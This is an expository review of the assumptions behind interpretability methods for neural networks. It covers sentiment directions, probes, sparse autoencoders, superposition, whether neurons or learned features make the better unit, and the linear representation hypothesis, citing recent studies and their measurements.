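# Assumptions in interpretability methods and how to judge whether they are adequate

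## What interpretability methods do and where assumptions enter

Interpretability research tries to explain which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how the network gets from that input to an output. This research is needed because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without assigning a meaning to any of those numbers.

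A neural network, unlike a brain, is fully open to inspection, because a researcher can record every number in it, change any of them and rerun the computation. But an explanation consists of statements such as "this part detects praise" or "the network relies on that part to choose the next word", and getting from the numbers to these statements takes modelling assumptions. A modelling assumption is something that a method takes to be true of the network in order to produce its explanation, but does not itself establish. A false assumption can still be adequate, meaning good enough for a particular use, but it can also invalidate the conclusion without any sign of this in the results.

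### How a transformer computes

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In the smallest model of the Qwen2.5 family the list has 896 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the computation in one layer is

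$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of material from other tokens. The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately:

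$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here the matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a larger number of hidden units, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden unit is a neuron, and its activation is a single number. More generally, an activation is the number or set of numbers the network computes at some internal point for a given input. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

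Each layer of a transformer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. This makes transformers appealing to study by decomposition. However, any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one.

### The main methods

Feature attribution scores each word or pixel in the input by its influence on a particular output, for instance by measuring how much the output changes when a pixel's value changes slightly.

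To probe a network, a researcher collects activations from one point in it for many labelled inputs and trains a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy means that information about the label can be recovered at that point.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons, in overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input or the computation that the network is thought to represent internally.

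Ablation and patching change an activation to see what happens to the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over a dataset. Patching replaces it with the value the same component had on another input. For example, a researcher might run the model on "This movie was great" but insert an activation from its run on "This movie was terrible".

Researchers also use these interventions to identify circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and checking whether it still produces the behaviour.

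### A sentiment direction and what it takes for granted

Suppose someone runs a set $P$ of positive and a set $N$ of negative film reviews through a language model, records an activation $a_x$ for each review $x$, averages within each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x.$$

The result, $v$, points from the average negative activation to the average positive one. The dot product of $v$ with a new activation tends to be higher for positive texts, so the researcher claims that the model has a "sentiment direction".

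*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) built sentiment directions by this subtraction and by four other methods, using template sentences of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". Removing a sentiment direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real one-sentence reviews by 76%. This is serious evidence, but the subtraction alone would yield a direction for any two sets of text whose averages differ. The announcement depends on at least five assumptions that the subtraction does not establish.

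One assumption is the choice of unit. The researcher has decided to explain a direction in the residual stream, at one layer and one position in the text. Tigges and colleagues took their activations at the adjective, while Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, took them at the last token of short emotional stories. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment information also accumulates at places with no emotional content, such as commas and names, and that nearly half of the accuracy lost by removing the direction came from removing it at commas alone. The layer matters too. In Qwen3-8B, Radwan found that a direction from the middle layer gave no information about the sentiment of a sentence, while one from near the end worked well.

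Methods also make assumptions about how a network encodes a concept. Using a single direction to represent sentiment assumes that the network places texts along a straight line, with negative texts at one end, positive texts at the other and neutral ones between. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a model that turns sentences into vectors. The neutral texts sat to one side of the line, so the texts together formed a curve like a banana. Although the straight line didn't match this shape exactly, scores along it still ranked texts usefully, correlating with human ratings at 0.64 to 0.70 across three collections of text.

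The subtraction also isolates sentiment only if averaging reduces all other information to noise with a mean of zero, an assumption Lyngbaek and colleagues state explicitly. If the positive reviews are longer, or mostly about comedies, the direction will also reflect length or comedy. A direction that Lyngbaek and colleagues built from literary texts, including nineteenth-century Danish hymns, scored Facebook posts almost as well as a direction built from the posts themselves (correlations of 0.66 and 0.68). Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test on the model Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along the mean-difference direction between positive and negative texts. This reversed the model's judgement for 81.8% of template sentences but only 17.4% of real reviews. The two groups studied different models, but the contrast suggests that a direction may still measure sentiment in new data while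 being much less effective at changing the model's judgement.

A fourth assumption is that the network uses the direction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two Qwen2.5 models. A classifier given only an activation's position along those directions distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Deleting the space that the directions span lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points. But it also disturbed the activations several times more than deleting a random space of the same dimension did. When Khan and colleagues scaled the deletion down to cause an equal disturbance, it lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random deletion did on tweets, and by 0.66 and 0.57 points more on film-review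 sentences.

Radwan reports far larger effects, a drop of 5.5 to 37.2 points compared with at most 0.88 for random directions. The two studies' figures are hard to compare because Radwan removed the direction at every layer and position, while Khan and colleagues did so at a single layer. Radwan also matched the random directions in length, but that does not make their removal equally disruptive. The smaller effects in Khan and colleagues' study do show that a property can be easy to recover from a network's activations even when the network's answers depend only slightly on that part of the activations.

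Finally, the researcher has named the arrow "sentiment". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (here an arrow in activation space) from its content (what the arrow stands for), and notes that the literature uses "feature" for both. Naming the arrow is therefore a further step that is easy to overlook. Radwan argues that a contrast between positive and negative texts mixes pleasantness with arousal, which is how calm or intense an emotion is. Radwan's own method takes the direction along which the averages for nine emotions vary most, and it had this problem when Radwan applied it to a model of brain recordings. Joy and fear fell at the same end, and the supposed axis of pleasantness separated pleasant from unpleasant recordings barely better than chance.

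### Explanations as surrogates

Concerns about assumptions in interpretability predate SAEs and circuits. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers declared models interpretable without defining the word, and that their goals were diverse and sometimes conflicting, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. Lipton had doubts about even linear models, the standard example of readable models, because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. By 2025 there were many methods, and critics had turned to their premises. Williams and colleagues singled out the belief that a network has one true decomposition into parts, which they think researchers often hold without examining it. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, still describe its core hypotheses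 about representation as not yet rigorously proven.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) offers a notation for comparing the assumptions of very different methods. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions.) The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network and is used to answer questions about it.

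Let $C$ be the network together with the distribution of inputs under study. A question $q$ about it has a true answer $q(C)$. An example is "what would the output probabilities be if this activation were zero?" A candidate explanation $e$ gives its own answer, $S_e(q)$. The researcher makes three choices: a class $\mathcal{E}$ of allowed explanations, a probability distribution $\mu$ over the questions that matter, and a discrepancy $D$ that scores how far one answer lies from another. The risk of an explanation is its average error,

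$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[\,D\big(q(C),\,S_e(q)\big)\,\big],$$

and the best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk.

Familiar scores drop out as special cases. For a linear probe, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the linear classifiers on a layer's activations, and every question has the form "which label goes with this activation?" If $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of wrong answers:

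$$L_\mu(e) = \Pr(\text{the probe's label is wrong}) = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

None of these questions involves changing anything in the network. For circuits, $\mathcal{E}$ contains subgraphs of the network, and the test is to ablate everything outside the candidate subgraph $c$ and compare outputs. A common discrepancy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. With $P_f$ for the full network's output distribution and $P_c$ for that of the circuit alone,

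$$L_\mu(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_f(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P_c(Y\mid x)\big)\,\big].$$

A faithful circuit is one for which this number is low.

Most of the assumptions behind the sentiment direction correspond to parts of the formula. The unit and form of encoding are part of $\mathcal{E}$, so a researcher who allows only single directions at one layer will find a single direction at that layer. The choice of reviews determines the inputs in $C$. Researchers can test whether the network uses the direction only if $\mu$ includes questions about interventions. The label "sentiment" is not in the formula because it is part of the researcher's description of the result.

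The notation does not specify which $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ to use, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a researcher could choose them to make a favoured explanation come out best. They demand that researchers report the choice, so that readers can recognise a narrow $\mathcal{E}$ as an assumption rather than a finding. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

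### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failures, which call for different remedies. The sentiment direction is open to all of them.

Estimation error is ordinary statistical error. Another sample of reviews would have given a somewhat different direction, and a researcher who tries many layers will eventually find one that seems to work. In Khan and colleagues' larger model, for example, the excess loss of 0.57 points on film-review sentences had a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.09, which excludes zero. But it was one of eight comparisons, and after correction for that its p-value was 0.11, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. More data and proper corrections help only with this kind of failure.

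Misspecification means that even the best explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ fits poorly. The residual risk, $\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)$, measures the error that this best explanation leaves. For example, suppose some reviews praise the acting but criticize the script, and a network represents the two verdicts separately. No single direction can answer questions about both, however many reviews the researcher collects. Only allowing richer explanations can fix this. The banana example from Lyngbaek and colleagues is a mild case of misspecification.

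An explanation is non-identifiable when other, incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. If every positive review in a sample is also excited, a direction for pleasantness and a direction for excitement may separate positive from negative reviews equally well, and more reviews of the same sort won't help distinguish them. In practice, non-identifiability can be hard to tell from noise. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to find sentiment directions in GPT-2 small, and the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). They interpreted the directions as noisy approximations of a single one. That may be right, but at a similarity of 0.73, almost half of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. If the directions still differed this much in much larger samples, noise could not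 be the reason.

The last failure is claiming more than the researcher measured. A probe's 90% accuracy measures how well it can recover sentiment from the activations, not whether the network uses the probe's direction to judge reviews. This is true even if the score is precise, carries little residual risk and is unique to one direction. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on a version of BERT, an earlier language model, with random weights, and the probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

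Causal methods can have the same mismatch. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers support a causal claim with faithfulness or a similar score but never state the assumptions under which the score would establish the claim. The paper argues that researchers should list those assumptions, test at least one of the central ones, and say how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

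## Assumptions about the parts of a network: neurons or learned features

A researcher has to decide what a network's parts are before finding out what any of them does. For MLP layers, the choice is usually between single neurons and learned directions, such as those in an SAE's dictionary. Much of the field preferred learned directions for years, but several groups went back to neurons in 2026. They argued that neurons had seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things largely because of how people had examined them.

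### What each choice assumes

Write $a_i(h)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ for the $i$-th column of the matrix $W_2$. The output of an MLP layer with $m$ neurons is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = b_2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(h)\,w_i .$$

Whenever neuron $i$ fires, it adds the same vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $a_i$. A description of the neuron therefore has to cover both the texts that make $a_i$ large (the input side) and the effect of adding $w_i$ on later layers and on the predicted token (the output side). Using neurons as units assumes that most of them have short descriptions of this kind.

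The architecture gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted every weight that reads from it or adds to it, the network would compute the same outputs (leaving aside the rescaling step), so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. The hidden units do, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, and rotating before $\sigma$ gives a different result from rotating after it. Researchers therefore call the hidden units a privileged basis. This doesn't guarantee that training will line concepts up with them.

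A learned direction can point anywhere in the space of activations and may involve hundreds of neurons. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. Using learned directions still requires assuming that the activations are close to sums of a few directions. The researcher must also decide how many directions to look for, and the explanation leaves out whatever the model trained to find them fails to reconstruct.

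### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they seemed to be widespread. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

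The leading explanation was superposition, which relies on a fact about high-dimensional geometry. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly so. The dot product of two random unit vectors exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ random vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. That bound is no greater than 1 as long as

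$$N \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4},$$

and so a set of that many nearly perpendicular directions must exist. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

Because feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If $k$ features with random directions in $d$ dimensions are active at strength 1, the noise in reading any one of them is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise is 0.1 when 100 features are active, but it is as large as the signal when 10,000 are. A network can therefore benefit from superposition only if its features are sparse, meaning that each input involves few of them. This is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features.

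If superposition is the problem, recovering the overlapping directions should help. Bricken and colleagues tried this by training an SAE with 4,096 directions on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. One of them then rated neurons and learned features for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. They also gave the language model Claude a written explanation of a neuron or feature and asked it which next tokens that neuron or feature would favour. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

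In this study, Bricken and colleagues had the rater view examples from the whole range of a unit's activation, because many neurons look simple if you see only the texts that activate them most strongly.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of SAEs does not establish that the hypothesis is correct.

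Bricken and colleagues gave a small example of another cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though the network stores no features in overlapping directions.

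A neuron or direction can look polysemantic because the researcher is looking for the wrong concept. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* considers a small network that multiplies two numbers using the identity $xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big]$. Its neurons respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$, so they would look polysemantic to someone expecting one neuron for $x$ and another for $y$. A comment under the essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction has two unrelated meanings. The essay still attributes a substantial share of real polysemanticity to superposition, and acknowledges that it does not demonstrate another cause in a real model.

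*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons that had learned from natural language. This was a more realistic test than earlier toy models, in which the experimenters had defined the features themselves. The normalised squared error was 0.078, so a layer can approximate a sparse layer eight times as wide, as the superposition hypothesis requires. But the experimenters imposed this compression, so the result does not show how far ordinary training produces it.

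### The return to neurons in 2026

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. Researchers tracing circuits had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Each of these coordinates is a mixture of hidden units, produced by $W_2$, and the output space has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead. Their main task required Llama 3.1 8B to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated influence on the choice, left the highest-ranking ones unchanged, set the rest to their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

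Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better method for estimating influence, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. This matched the results with SAE features.

In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons and selected 23 by hand for their meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Rescaling the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched each group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

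These experiments support neurons as an efficient unit for circuits, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. The hand selection left out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped build the original case against treating neurons as the parts of a network, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In many current models a neuron can fire strongly with either sign, so the essay counts its positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

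Cammarata attributes most of the apparent jumble in what a neuron detects to its range widening during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last seem unrelated unless one knows the middle step, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". Cammarata also found that smaller versions of an image network used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

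In the essay, Cammarata also withdraws a famous piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and they used the circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across unrelated neurons and then recovered. The geometric argument for superposition does not depend on this example, but the example had made it much easier to believe that real networks use the geometry.

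Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than the percentages. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The superposition hypothesis attributes this difficulty to a shortage of neurons, but here most of it disappeared though the model was no larger. For language models, Cammarata offers audits but no such experiment, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

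*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues concluded that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

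Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating an ablated neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best. The comparison with random text is easy to pass, because a description such as "passages about Colorado" would succeed even if the neuron fired for only half of such passages. The simulation result is stronger evidence, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires from one token to the next. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions.

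In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone would make it a textbook case of polysemanticity. An automated description based on those inputs does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

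### How many neurons, and on what text

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues had measured in one model holds in others. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew.

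| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A smaller share of a larger model is active on any one token, so "sparse" is a fair description. But a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would still have to explain 286,000 activations, however clear each one is, though in every family the number of activations to explain grew more slowly than the parameter count.

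The original figure of 7.8% did not count a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it in the same study, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggested.

In another check, inneratom-ai examined why expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. They looked this way only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B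 and warns that the result may not carry over, because that router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

More generally, the description of a unit depends on the texts a researcher tests it on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises this problem with both Goodfire publications. If the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, success on ordinary text is weak evidence. The post proposes testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It reports no measurements, but Shone and Dunlap cite an earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

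For example, a researcher with a collection of religious texts would probably label the "John" neuron "Gospel authors", and one with a collection of security manuals would label it "password crackers". Each label would predict the neuron's firing well on more texts from the same collection but fail on texts from the other. Descriptions of learned features depend on the chosen texts in the same way. The features' directions also depend on the data, because the SAE learned them from activations on some dataset.

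### Why the same neurons can look clean or tangled

The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in 2023, and roughly nine in ten poles had one main function in 2026. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and Arora and colleagues suggest that later changes in architecture have favoured sparser neurons. But the studies also measured different things.

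Researchers differ partly in how weak an activation has to be before they ignore it. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on how far down one looks, although weak activations mostly add related things, such as stories of other voyages for a neuron that fires on the Titanic. If weak activations do almost nothing, Cammarata is right to discount them, and the 2.9% result suggests that they do little on average. But a neuron's rare, weak second meaning might matter only on a few unusual inputs, and those may be the important ones for safety. Bricken and colleagues found that learned features also fitted their descriptions better at high activations than at low ones, so a fair comparison has to use the same cut-off for neurons and features.

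The count also depends on what the researcher accepts as one concept. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. It might have two unrelated meanings, or it might respond to words ending in "-ado". With learned features, the same ambiguity appears as feature splitting. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on the same network, one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits) became three. One fired more on letters, one fired more on digits, and one fired on strings that encode readable text. The method doesn't determine whether "base64" is one concept or three. A researcher can always make units look cleaner by accepting broader concepts, so the percentage of clean units means little until someone applies the same standard to a comparison set, such as random directions.

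As the "John" example shows, a neuron can seem polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not when judged by its outputs. Which view is better depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know why the model said "John" needs to look at the neuron's effect on the output. A researcher who wants to detect when a conversation turns to hacking needs to look at the inputs, because the neuron would also give false alarms on the Bible. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

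### Observations that would favour each unit

The case for neurons would be much stronger if their descriptions predicted both when they fire and what effect they have when the model reads the unusual texts that testingthewaters lists, and if neurons clearly beat random directions when the same rater judged both. Single neurons failed the second comparison in vision models in 2013. It would also help if removing weak activations remained harmless on difficult tasks, where a small average loss could hide a large failure.

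The case for treating learned directions as the parts of a network would gain most from a clear example of what the car circuit seemed to be. In such an example, a concept is spread over neurons that individually have little to do with it, and a later part of the network uses their combination. Finding an interpretable direction is not enough, because the direction may only summarize what several individually interpretable neurons do together. Evidence that a layer computes with more independent features than it has neurons would be even more direct support.

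The right unit may also differ between parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons. Among other reasons, Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be the right unit for an MLP layer but would not help with the residual stream, which has no neurons.

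## Assumptions about how information is encoded: linear, sparse and independent

To divide the residual stream into parts, researchers must assume something about how the network stores information there. Most choose the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has a direction in activation space and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. SAEs and the search for a single sentiment direction both depend on this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that researchers do not all mean the same thing by it.

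### The hypothesis and the claims made in its name

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, set out an exact version. Let $x$ be an activation of $d$ numbers, and let $D$ be a dictionary, meaning a matrix whose $N$ columns $D_1,\dots,D_N$ are directions of length 1. Then, up to a small error,

$$x \approx Dz = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i D_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The definition also requires that $N$ be much larger than $d$, that different columns be nearly perpendicular, and that at most a small number $k$ of the $z_i$ differ from zero. Without this last condition, sparsity, any dictionary that spans the space would satisfy the equation for every activation, including random noise.

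People who invoke the hypothesis often mean only part of it. Some mean that the dot product of the activation with a direction recovers a feature's strength, which is what a probe tests. Others mean that adding a direction to the activation changes the feature, so that the model behaves as if the input had been different. Steering experiments test this second claim. Neither method tests whether whole activations are sparse sums of features.

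The vector that changes a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for cats and happiness. For a simple numerical example, suppose a network writes "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$, so that $x = z_{\text{cat}}(1,0) + z_{\text{happy}}(1,1)$. Adding $(1,0)$ raises the cat feature without changing the happiness feature. But the dot product of $x$ with $(1,0)$ is $z_{\text{cat}} + z_{\text{happy}}$, so a happy text about dogs would register as a text about cats. The vector $(1,-1)$ reads $z_{\text{cat}}$ exactly because it is perpendicular to $(1,1)$.

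Reading features linearly also requires more dimensions than reading them by an unrestricted method. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store $N$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. If any method of recovery is allowed, a classical result about reconstructing sparse signals implies that a number proportional to $k\log(N/k)$ is enough. If a single dot product must recover each feature, they proved that a number proportional to $k^2\log N$ is enough and that nearly as many are necessary.

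The proof that this many dimensions are enough is short. If every overlap between two features' directions is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features of strength at most 1 cause a total error below $\varepsilon$. The argument about nearly perpendicular directions that supports superposition shows that directions with such small overlaps exist whenever

$$d \ge \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

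The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with $d$, even if every feature must be linearly readable. This removes a theoretical objection to the hypothesis, but the guarantee requires many dimensions. By this formula, a million features with 10 active and an error below 0.5 need about 22,000 dimensions. With 100 active, they need 2.2 million, which is more than if each feature had its own dimension. A real network may need far fewer, because the guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features, whereas the errors from a typical combination partly cancel.

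### A version that evidence could refute

Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, and a weak one, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample would refute the strong hypothesis, and there are several candidates, including a small recurrent network that encodes a token's position in the size of its activations. Most papers rely on the weak hypothesis, which no counterexample can refute because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those represented as directions.

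Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity should name the model, the place in it, the feature and the dataset, and state whether the claim is about how the representation forms or how the model uses it. A claim about formation is true if a linear map predicts the feature from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance. A claim about use is true if a specified change to the activation produces the matching change in the output.

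Whether information appears to be linearly encoded can depend on how researchers label it and which dataset they use. In a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead trained the probes to identify which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

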